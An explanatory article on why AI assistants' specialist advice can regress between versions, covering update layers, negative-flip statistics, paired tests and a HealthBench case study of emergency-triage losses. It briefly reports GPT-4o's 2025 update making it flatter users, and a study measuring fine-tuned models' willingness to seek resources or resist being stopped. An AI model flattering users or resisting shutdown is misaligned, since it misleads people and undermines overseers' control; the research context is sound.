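# Why AI models get worse at specialist advice between versions, and how labs notice

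## How a deployed model is updated and what counts as a regression

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write, answer questions and converse from very large collections of text. People use these assistants to write code and letters and to get advice. In a study of ChatGPT use with data up to mid-2025, OpenAI classed 49% of messages as "Asking" and concluded that people value the product most as an advisor.

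Companies revise their AI assistants every few weeks or months. A revision that improves an assistant on average can still make its advice worse in one field, such as emergency medicine or tax. Software testers call this a regression, which the glossary of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB, 2018) defines as a degradation in quality "due to a change". Applying the term to language models requires care because an assistant has many parts that can change, and the quality of advice is harder to determine than that of a payroll program.

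### The layers under one product name

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Pre-training sets them by having the model predict the next word across a huge body of writing. The result can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so post-training adjusts the same weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the base model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. Then they have it answer prompts, score the answers on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new post-training but under the same name, so someone who used GPT-4o in June 2024 and again in April 2025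 was using two different sets of weights.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. It is separate from the model's weights, and engineers can change it in hours. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. It began restoring the older weights on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

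Routing determines which model answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a router that, in autumn 2025, sent the parts of a conversation that showed acute distress to a different model. They also describe a fallback to GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Tools are programs a model can call on, such as web search. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering developers healthcare configurations of several existing models, according to its *Changelog*. These pair a model with software tailored to clinical questions, and the model's web searches use a dedicated index of medical sources. Even if the weights are the same as in the ordinary product, the advice may well differ.

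The last kind of update changes the serving settings, which control how the company's computers run the model. One of them determines how long the model reasons before it answers. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the reasoning time for the two lower settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster replies, but it mistakenly reduced the time for the "Extended" setting too. People who had chosen "Extended" got less reasoning for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the setting on February 4.

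Changes to these upper layers alone can harm quality. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that limited reply length. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) saw no change.

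### Snapshots and names that move

A snapshot is one fixed set of weights. Developers who build on a model can usually request a particular snapshot by its full identifier, which engineers call pinning. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights behind an existing identifier and ships any new version under a new one. The names can be misleading, though, because claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, while the almost identical claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version.

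Other model names are designed to point to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT's paying subscribers currently get, and OpenAI changed that model in August, October and November 2026. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" names with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's explanation from 2023 that customers could pin the version because some tasks might get worse even though most metrics had improved.

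Pinning a model version protects customers less than it seems to. Anthropic notes that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) and the sampling logic can all change while the weights stay fixed, and they can also break. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records a bug that degraded a small percentage of answers from Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and InfoQ (2025) counted three separate infrastructure bugs in that episode. Pins also expire. OpenAI retires old models after a notice period meant to give customers time to test the replacement. A person who opens the ChatGPT app to ask about a rash has no pin at all and gets whatever system the app is running that day.

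### Advisory domains

An advisory domain is a field where people ask a model what to do and usually cannot check the answer themselves, such as health, law, tax, finance or personal crisis. Programming is mostly not one, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

There is fairly good evidence that lay people cannot check medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from a telemedicine site and asked four physicians to grade the answers. They then mixed some of these answers with real doctors' replies and showed them to 300 people without medical training. Participants guessed the source correctly about half the time, which is chance, and rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' replies. That language model is long out of date, but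 readers still have difficulty. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot replies about common complaints. These readers did better and on the whole trusted wrong advice less, but 36% accepted a wrong reply about a headache with disturbed vision as accurate, and 27% accepted one about chest pain.

Errors in these fields also come to light late, often through the harm they cause. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites the case of a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on how to eat less salt. A taxpayer may not learn that an answer was wrong until the tax office writes. Tax is also difficult because demand is seasonal. Anthropic (2026) saw tax requests surge just before the American filing deadline of April 15, so an update released in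 May will not be in use during a full tax season for most of a year.

Experts who could catch the errors sooner are scarce. Shekar and colleagues needed four practising physicians to grade 150 short answers. Denecke and Gabarron used none, and report that they labelled their own replies as accurate or inaccurate by standard medical knowledge. Many users also lack access to an expert. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), some people told Claude they had turned to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

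Finally, each specialist domain accounts for a small share of traffic. Anthropic sampled one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6% of these sought personal guidance, meaning that the person asked what they should do. Health and wellness made up 27% of that 6%, and personal finance 11%. Guidance on health is therefore about 1.6% of conversations and guidance on finance about 0.65%, excluding general questions about either subject. If an update lowered the quality of financial guidance by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average over all conversations would fall by only 0.13 of a point. An average gain of about 0.13 of a point in the other conversations would offset that drop.

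A short calculation shows how these difficulties multiply. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, ask how many answers a developer must read to discover that a model neglects some requirement. Let p be the chance that any one answer reveals the fault. It is the product of three chances: that the requirement applies to the question, that the model violates it, and that the reader notices. The chance that N answers reveal nothing is (1 − p)^N, so a developer who wants to be 95% sure of finding the fault needs

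N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

If the requirement applies to 20% of questions, the model violates it on half of those, and the reader always notices, then p is 0.1 and N is 29. If the reader notices only one violation in ten, which is a reasonable assumption for a layperson reading about drug interactions, p drops to 0.01 and N rises to about 300.

### What a regression is

An update causes a regression on a task when the older version gives better answers on that task than the newer one does under the same conditions.

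In this definition, the "task" includes the kind of question and the kind of person who asks it. The "conditions" are everything kept the same in the comparison: the tools, the reasoning time, the length of the conversation, and the grading standard. The "version" can be a snapshot, or the product with all its layers as users had it on a given date. Both comparisons are legitimate, but their results can differ. If a company ships new weights and removes web search on the same day, the new snapshot may beat the old one under the same conditions while the product gives worse advice than it did the day before. Anyone who reports a regression has to state whether the snapshot or the product got worse.

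A regression is a decline from the previous version, so a model that falls from 95% to 90% correct has regressed, though it may still be the best adviser on the market. Improvement doesn't make a model reliable either, and nobody should rely on one that has risen from 40% to 45%. An update can also raise the average score over all questions while turning some right answers wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this across several model families.

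*MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on making model updates compatible with earlier versions, sorts questions into four groups according to whether the old and new models answer them correctly. Only questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong count as regressions. People often report other problems as regressions, most commonly advice that was always poor. The bromide case shows that an assistant can give dangerous advice, but without an earlier version's answer to the same question, it isn't evidence that an update made the advice worse.

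Stale advice is a separate problem, in which the model stays the same but the facts change. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data thin out or stop. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and January 2025 as the date up to which its knowledge is most reliable. If a tax threshold or treatment guideline changes later, the model will get it wrong unless a search tool supplies the new one. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related weakness by pairing 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with invented "outdated" counterparts and building 4,290 patient scenarios from them. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice in 90% of cases but rejected the outdated advice in only about 40%, so apparently a model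 can know a new rule and still accept the old one.

Testing both snapshots against the current rule separates staleness from regression. If both fail, the advice is out of date, and if only the newer one fails, the update caused a regression. The answer key also has to be current, because a newer version that has learned the new rule will score worse than its predecessor if it is graded against last year's rule.

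Answers can also get worse by chance, because language models pick their words partly at random. The same snapshot can answer a question well once and badly an hour later. For this reason OpenAI has published results on a "4/4 reliability" test, which counts a question as solved only if the model succeeds in all four attempts. If a model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time is asked it twice, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the first answer will be right and the second wrong, even though the model hasn't changed. A pair of screenshots from before and after an update is therefore very weak evidence that the model got worse. Companies have the same problem when they review large numbers of reports. Anthropic found the first complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

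### Hard cases

Suppose a new version states more correct facts about a medicine and gives fewer warnings. Whether this is a regression depends largely on which warnings it dropped. Yang and colleagues' list of requirements for health advice separates two kinds of warning: a disclaimer that the assistant is not a licensed practitioner, and an alert that certain symptoms need immediate professional care. Losing the disclaimer may do little harm. Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, though they measured only what people said they would do in imagined situations. If the new version drops the alert, it has regressed in urgency despite being more accurate, because extra correct facts don't make up for a patient staying at home when they need immediate care.

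A new version may ask more questions before it answers. When a parent writes that a child has a fever, for example, the old version gives general advice immediately, while the new one first asks for the child's age and temperature. A grader who reads only the first reply will mark the new version down because that reply contains no advice, but one who reads the whole conversation may find the advice much better. However, some parents will close the app after the first reply, and for a symptom like chest pain, the delay itself is harmful. Whether the change counts as a regression can be decided only once the test conditions specify how long the conversation runs and how the user behaves. It makes sense to grade the conversation at the point where a real person would act.

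If an update serves clinicians better and patients worse, it is an improvement on one task and a regression on the other, because the definition treats the two groups as separate tasks. An average of the two results would describe neither group's experience. When Yang and colleagues tested pairs of requirements, about 11% of the pairs conflicted, meaning that asking for one made the model worse at the other by more than five points. In explanations of computer code, asking for a beginner-friendly explanation cut the model's coverage of matters such as error handling by up to 41%. Plain language for patients and full detail for doctors probably conflict in much the same way.

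An update can improve some aspects of a model's answers and worsen others. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3, checking the answers separately against each of twenty requirements per task. Performance held steady or improved in most comparisons but regressed in 22.9% of them. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce text that a reader could skim.

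Large losses fell mostly on requirements that the prompt left unstated. Of the unstated requirements, 5.9% regressed by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, together showed a similar gap (4.3% against 2.3%). This is a particular problem for advisory domains. A developer can write "flag symptoms that need urgent care" into a prompt and test for it after every update, but a frightened person may type only the symptom.

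## Measuring a loss between two versions

Suppose a lab puts the same 1,000 questions to the old and the new version of a model. The old version answers 800 correctly and the new one 820, so accuracy has risen from 80% to 82%. To find out whether anyone lost by the update, the lab has to line up the two sets of answers question by question:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
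| **Old version right** | 740 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 80 | 120 |

The new version has gained 80 answers and lost 60. Each lost answer is a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is the chance that the new version fails on a question the old one got right:

Pr[new wrong | old right] = 60 / 800 = 7.5%.

Some papers divide by all the questions instead, which gives 6% here, so published rates can't be compared until one has checked the denominator.

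### Where the measure comes from

The term "negative flip" comes from image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of one network that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Both copies labelled 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the photographs. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on about 5% of the photographs without changing the accuracy. The researchers also trained a new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one had got right. This reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of all images, while the error rate stayed at about 30%.

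Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same thing in language models. They retrained BERT, a small model that sorts sentences into categories, changing only the random seed. On four tasks, this alone caused between 2.3% and 4.2% of the test items to go from right to wrong. In one upgrade to a larger BERT, accuracy rose by 0.35 of a percentage point, but 2.8% of the items went from right to wrong.

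Retraining therefore normally causes some negative flips, so finding a few is weak evidence that the new version is worse. The more important questions are whether losses outnumber gains and whether the losses are concentrated in one field.

### Trying to predict the flips

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Jia Sheng and Yiwei Lu tested whether a lab could tell which answers had gone wrong without paying experts to grade them. They ran six pairs of successive open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six benchmarks, two each of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They treated one pair, Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the newer model was so much stronger. In the other five pairs, the new version got wrong between 25% and 29% of the questions that the old version had answered correctly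 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. The lowest rate came from an update that raised accuracy by 14 points.

Sheng and Lu then looked for warning signs of flips. Some signals needed only one version, such as its confidence in its answer, the gap between its top two options, and how widely it spread its attention over the text. Others compared the two versions, for example by how much the update had changed the probabilities of the words in an answer, or how far the model's internal representation of the text had shifted. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

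On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence was a good predictor, at 0.82 to 0.85, and the other single-model signals rarely improved on it. On harder mathematics and on programming, confidence predicted less well. The comparisons of probabilities helped more often there, but they made the prediction worse for some updates. No signal was best across all tasks and updates.

Those scores also depend on knowing which questions the old version got right, which a company doesn't know for live traffic. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped to about 0.6. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three cases. A comparison signal caught between 27% and 31% of the flips, but overall accuracy clearly improved in only one case.

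All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants are thought to have, and ran without a reasoning phase. Several signals require access to a model's internals, which closed products don't give to outsiders. Some of the programming results rest on as few as ten flips. None of the six benchmarks tests advice, so it is unknown whether confidence would flag a bad answer about a rash or a tax return. For now, to find out whether a model's advice in a field got worse, a lab has to collect questions from that field and have the answers graded.

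### The paired test

Chance could account for some of the gap between 80 gains and 60 losses. The usual check is McNemar's test (1947). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for language models.

Its logic is simple. The 740 questions that both versions got right and the 120 that both got wrong don't help to decide which version is better, so the test ignores them. That leaves 140 questions on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The test therefore asks how often 140 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 80 to 60. McNemar's formula gives a quick approximation:

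(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (60 − 80)² / 140 = 2.86.

In a standard chi-square table with one degree of freedom, 2.86 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. This means two equally good versions would produce a split at least this lopsided about 9% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so the two-point improvement in the example is not established.

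Pairing makes small losses easier to detect. Treating 80% and 82% as scores on two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions would give a p-value of about 0.25, because the luck of drawing easy or hard questions would count twice. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, at accuracy and flip rates typical of compressed models, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. With pairing and about 20,000 questions, they could detect a drop of 0.3 percentage points.

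Tests of specialist advice rarely have 20,000 graded questions. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 questions concern tax, and the number answered correctly falls from 32 to 26. The new version lost eight of those 32, a negative flip rate of 25%, and gained two others. If each of the ten changed answers were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, there would be 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 56 of them (5.5%) would include eight or more losses. The two-sided test also counts outcomes with eight or more gains, which doubles the probability to about 0.11.

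Tax accuracy fell 15 points, from 80% to 65%, but the result is not significant. With 80 questions in the same proportions (16 lost, 4 gained), p would be about 0.01, because the larger sample would provide more evidence of the same 15-point loss.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which checks only for losses, so the p-value is not doubled. That is reasonable if the tester chooses it before seeing the results, but p for the 40-question slice would still be 0.055.

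### How many questions a slice needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a loss that really exists. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, Kübler and colleagues derive the approximation

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/f)),

where N is the number of questions, δ is the true fall in accuracy, f is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Put in the tax figures (N = 40, δ = 0.15, f = 0.25) and the power is about 60%. The approximation flatters so small a slice, and an exact calculation puts the figure nearer 50%. A lab with 40 tax questions would thus miss a 15-point loss about half the time. With 80 questions the formula gives about 85%.

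Smaller losses take many more questions to detect. If a quarter of the answers change between versions, a lab needs roughly 620 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall, and someone who knows tax has to grade each one twice.

Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening the test by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness added, and got the same result every time on 5,604 of them. Removing these nearly halved the test and kept more than 85% of the flips that appeared when they compressed the model. Dropping questions looks riskier for a real update in an advisory domain, because new post-training can disturb answers that used to be steady, whereas a compressed model is still nearly the same model. For example, a tester should keep a question about chest pain that the old version always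 got right.

When a test finds no significant loss, the report should state how large a loss the test could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) requires this in its method. For the 40 tax questions, a 95% interval runs from a loss of about 30 points to no loss, so "no significant regression in tax" would be true but badly misleading.

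Real advice is also rarely just right or wrong, so graders usually score it against a list of criteria. They sometimes adjust for length, because longer answers tend to score higher. For such scores, Kübler and colleagues replace the coin tosses with a permutation test. In its simplest form, a computer repeatedly swaps the old and new scores at random within each question and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

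### Testing many slices at once

A lab that tests many fields runs into the opposite error, a false alarm. If it checks 40 slices at the 5% level after an update that changed nothing, it will get two false alarms on average (40 × 0.05). If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. On small slices, the exact test's false-alarm rate is somewhat below 5%. With ten changed answers, the test flags a change only if they split at least nine to one, which happens by chance about 2% of the time. Even at that rate, 40 slices produce at least one false alarm more often than not.

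The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. The correction also hides real losses. The result on the 80-question tax slice, where p is about 0.01, no longer counts as significant. Even 120 questions in the same proportions would give a p of about 0.0014, just above the threshold.

Kübler and colleagues propose a better-targeted method, the max drop test. It picks the slice with the strongest evidence of a loss, simulates many updates in which nothing changed, and counts how often the worst slice looks at least that bad by chance. In their simulations, this test was the most powerful method when only one benchmark had declined, while pooling all the questions worked best when the decline was general. In the worked example, pooling would miss the loss in tax because gains elsewhere outweigh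 it.

Kaplan met the same problem when he fine-tuned two small open models on harmful medical advice and looked for side effects on their behaviour, such as a willingness to seek more resources or resist being stopped. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, but two of the seven shifted clearly. Because he had picked those two after seeing the data, he wrote new questions for them and reported only those results. Labs could do the same with slices. If a first pass over 40 fields suggests losses in three or four, experts can write new questions for those fields and test again, which takes far less work than tripling every slice.

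Before a lab lets such a test block a release, it has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. That depends partly on the consequences of each kind of error. Missing a loss in crisis advice is much worse than spending an unnecessary week on checks.

### Noise from the model itself

Even with random sampling switched off, identical weights can give different answers. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of about 25,000 results flipped. When they changed the serving software or the hardware, the figure rose to as much as 2.8%. This happens because computers add long lists of numbers in slightly different orders, which produces tiny rounding differences that can change which word the model chooses. Accuracy barely changed because losses and gains cancelled out.

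Kaplan begins with a null test, comparing two samples from one unchanged model. The difference should be zero, so any difference that appears shows how much apparent change is noise. A flip rate of 3% between two versions means little if two samples from the old version differ almost as often.

Asking each question several times helps separate real changes from noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 exam questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times each. To decide whether performance on a question had really changed, he used a measure from clinical psychology that tests whether a patient has improved by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall but got worse at law, where four questions improved for every five that deteriorated. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher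 than Llama 3 overall but got worse at physics. For the Llama pair, he also compared his results with the usual method of asking each question once. The single run missed 42% of the changes he had identified, and a quarter of the changes it did flag were noise.

These percentages are probably less reliable than they look. Cacioli counts a shift of at least two correct answers in ten as reliable for every question, but an unchanged model that gets a question right half the time will show a shift that large about half the time. He also shuffled the version labels to see what chance would produce, and the total number of deteriorated questions in the Qwen pair fell within that range. The loss in law is therefore suggestive at best. Repeated sampling is still worthwhile, because a single run will often miss a loss as serious as a fall from nine correct answers in ten to six.

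### Lost ability or changed behaviour

A negative flip may occur because the new version can no longer work out the answer, or because it still can but responds differently to the same prompt. The best-known dispute over which explanation applies dates from the summer of 2023 and concerns models that are now long out of date.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The most striking result was on prime numbers, where Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy had "plummeted" from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users took this as proof that the models were getting worse, as they had suspected for months. But James Zou, one of the three researchers, told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better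 or worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the guess had changed. They also argued that a model gains its abilities in pre-training, which companies don't repeat for a routine update, and that the cheaper training afterwards mostly changes its behaviour.

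The revised study of October 2023 used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy on this set fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version, which is about what guessing would give. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the June version called almost everything composite. Their account of the March version fits less well, because that version recognised about 70% of the composites in the revised test. The difference is probably because Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every composite with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues had kept these easier numbers.

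The June version had also stopped showing its work. When prompted to think step by step, its replies averaged four characters, compared with 638 in March. That instruction had raised the March version's accuracy by 24 points but made no difference to the June version's, so some of the drop in accuracy came from the prompt no longer working.

The programming result is a clearer case of changed behaviour. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the testing site couldn't run. Once the researchers removed these marks, the June version solved more of the problems than the March version, 70% compared with 52%.

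The study also included 340 questions from the American medical licensing exam, the closest of its tasks to specialist advice. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers (about 42) changed, for a net loss of about 14 correct answers. If every change was between right and wrong, the new version lost about 28 correct answers and gained about 14, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.04. (If some answers changed from one wrong option to another, the p-value would be lower.) This would be modest evidence of a loss on its own, but it is weaker because it was one of sixteen comparisons, eight tasks for each of two models. The researchers checked for noise on a different task, which used opinion questions. Repeated runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 2.8% of these questions in March and 7.0% in June, while 27% of its answers changed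 between the two versions.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later summed up their position by saying that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. This is a mostly fair reading of that study. Their argument from pre-training is weaker when an update replaces the underlying model, as can happen in a move to a new generation or a smaller model.

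Prompts still affect the result in current models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of commercial and open models grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. With one fixed prompt, the change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another, which has the model check the passage against a list of questions, the same change raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A developer would have judged the new version much worse or somewhat better depending on the prompt. Random variation probably doesn't explain this, since agreement barely changed when Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times.

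Three experiments help to distinguish lost ability from changed behaviour. The quickest is to reword the question. If the new version fails on "what should I do about this headache?" but succeeds when someone adds "list any signs of an emergency", it can still identify those signs and has only stopped listing them unprompted.

Asking a model the same question many times shows how often it gives the right answer. If the old version succeeded in nine attempts out of ten and the new one succeeds in three, the new version still has some of the ability. No success in fifty attempts suggests that the ability is gone or that something is suppressing it. On multiple-choice questions, the tester has to allow for lucky guesses.

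In the most thorough experiment, testers tune the prompt's wording separately for the old and new models on practice questions, then compare the models on questions they didn't use for tuning. If the gap closes, the old prompt caused it. If the gap remains, lost ability becomes more likely, though the testers may have missed a better prompt.

How a company fixes the loss depends on whether the model has lost an ability or only stopped using it. A line in the system prompt may restore a behaviour the model is still capable of, but a lost ability probably requires more training or a return to the older weights. The distinction matters little to a person asking for advice. Someone with chest pain describes it once, in their own words, and reads one reply. If the old version urged emergency care nine times in ten and the new one does so six times in ten, the share of people who miss the warning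 rises from one in ten to four in ten, even if the model can still give it.

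## Health advice from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

Health is the area of advice with the fullest public record of a regression. OpenAI runs a medical test on successive versions of the model that answers ordinary questions in ChatGPT, and publishes the scores in its system cards, which report its tests of each model at release. In late 2025 that model was GPT-5.1 Instant. GPT-5.2 Instant followed in December, GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May (there was no GPT-5.4 Instant). In August the company replaced the Instant line with two versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

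### How HealthBench works

OpenAI published its test, HealthBench, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, some with patients or relatives and some with clinicians. The model has to write the best possible reply to the user's last message (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). A group of 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric, or marking scheme, for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria in total. Each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or appropriate escalation, and adds or subtracts points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

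The score for a conversation is the number of points the reply earns, divided by the most it could have earned:

score = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points.

Suppose someone writes that they have the worst headache of their life. The rubric gives 10 points for urging emergency care, 5 for asking about fever or weakness, and 5 for plain language. A reply that urges emergency care in dense jargon scores 10 out of 20, or 50%. A reply that asks about fever in plain language but never mentions emergency care also scores 50%. The second reply could lead to the person's death, but both count equally in the average.

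HealthBench has two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that leading models handled badly. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and, according to AI News, uses a criterion only if most of the physicians who reviewed it agreed that it suited the conversation. These criteria cover basic behaviour that a good model should almost never get wrong, such as sending someone to hospital in an emergency. Instant models therefore score around 95% on Consensus, but only 17% to 27% on Hard.

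Another language model grades the answers. At launch it was GPT-4.1, and OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A grader that marks two versions down equally doesn't distort the comparison between them, but updates often change a model's style. If the grader tends to miss warnings of only a few words, a terser version will score lower than it should.

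### The March 2026 results

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it had designed partly to use fewer caveats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) compares it with its predecessor:

| | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench** | 55.4% | 54.1% | −1.3 |
| **HealthBench Hard** | 26.8% | 25.9% | −0.9 |
| **HealthBench Consensus** | 95.8% | 95.3% | −0.5 |
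| **Average answer length (characters)** | 2,101 | 2,140 | +39 |

OpenAI called this "slightly worse performance at essentially matched length". It then broke down the Consensus score and listed the main changes of more than two points in particular kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Change |
|---|---|
| **Emergency triage, especially when to ask for context before a referral** | −10.1 |
| **Accuracy when local healthcare context matters but is unclear** | −5.5 |
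| **Asking for important missing information** | +4.4 |
| **Hedging when the uncertainty can't be resolved** | +4.0 |

The card gives these changes as percentages, but they are most likely percentage points, because it also writes the fall from 55.4% to 54.1% as "-1.3%".

OpenAI didn't publish how much each behaviour counts towards the total, but a simple calculation shows how a ten-point loss can fit inside a half-point one. If each of the four behaviours made up 7% of the Consensus score and nothing else changed, the total would change by

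0.07 × (−10.1 − 5.5 + 4.4 + 4.0) = 0.07 × (−7.2) ≈ −0.5.

The losses in triage and local context would lower the total by 0.7 and 0.4 points, and the gains in asking and hedging would raise it by 0.6. Anyone who saw only the total would conclude that almost nothing had changed. Press coverage suggests that people read the card this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* mentions "a small hit" on health questions but doesn't mention emergencies.

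"When to seek context before referral" covers cases whose urgency depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. A baby's fever, for example, may need a doctor tonight or only rest and fluids, depending on the baby's age and other symptoms. A model can fail by asking questions when the danger is already clear, or by giving a verdict without asking. OpenAI doesn't specify which mistake became more common. Asking needless questions would fit the rest of the results, because a model that has learned to ask more questions will probably also ask some when it should send the person to hospital. It is also the more dangerous mistake if the user waits for the next reply before acting. Giving a verdict without asking could send people to hospital needlessly, or keep them at home when they should go.

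Because of the loss in local context, someone who doesn't mention their country may get the wrong emergency number, or be told to see a kind of specialist they can't book directly in their health system.

### Could chance explain the losses?

OpenAI gave no confidence intervals for these changes. If the score on a single conversation typically moved by 20 to 40 points between the two versions, the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) for the overall score would be roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points over 5,000 conversations. The fall of 1.3 points is at least twice that, so it is probably real. On the 1,000 conversations of HealthBench Hard, the standard error would be roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points, so the fall of 0.9 points could easily be chance.

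The triage result is harder to assess because the card doesn't say how many conversations it is based on. Suppose there were 200, with 30 going from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. McNemar's test statistic would be (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10, giving a p-value of about 0.002. If there were only 40 conversations, with 6 going from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the fall would still be ten points, but the exact p-value would be 0.29. OpenAI also picked out the largest changes from a longer list of behaviours, and chance tends to exaggerate the largest changes in any list.

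Still, a ten-point loss would be hard to dismiss on criteria chosen because physicians agreed on them. OpenAI also named triage as one of the model's main weaknesses, which it had no commercial reason to invent. GPT-5.3 Instant probably did get worse at triage, by an amount that could be well above or below ten points.

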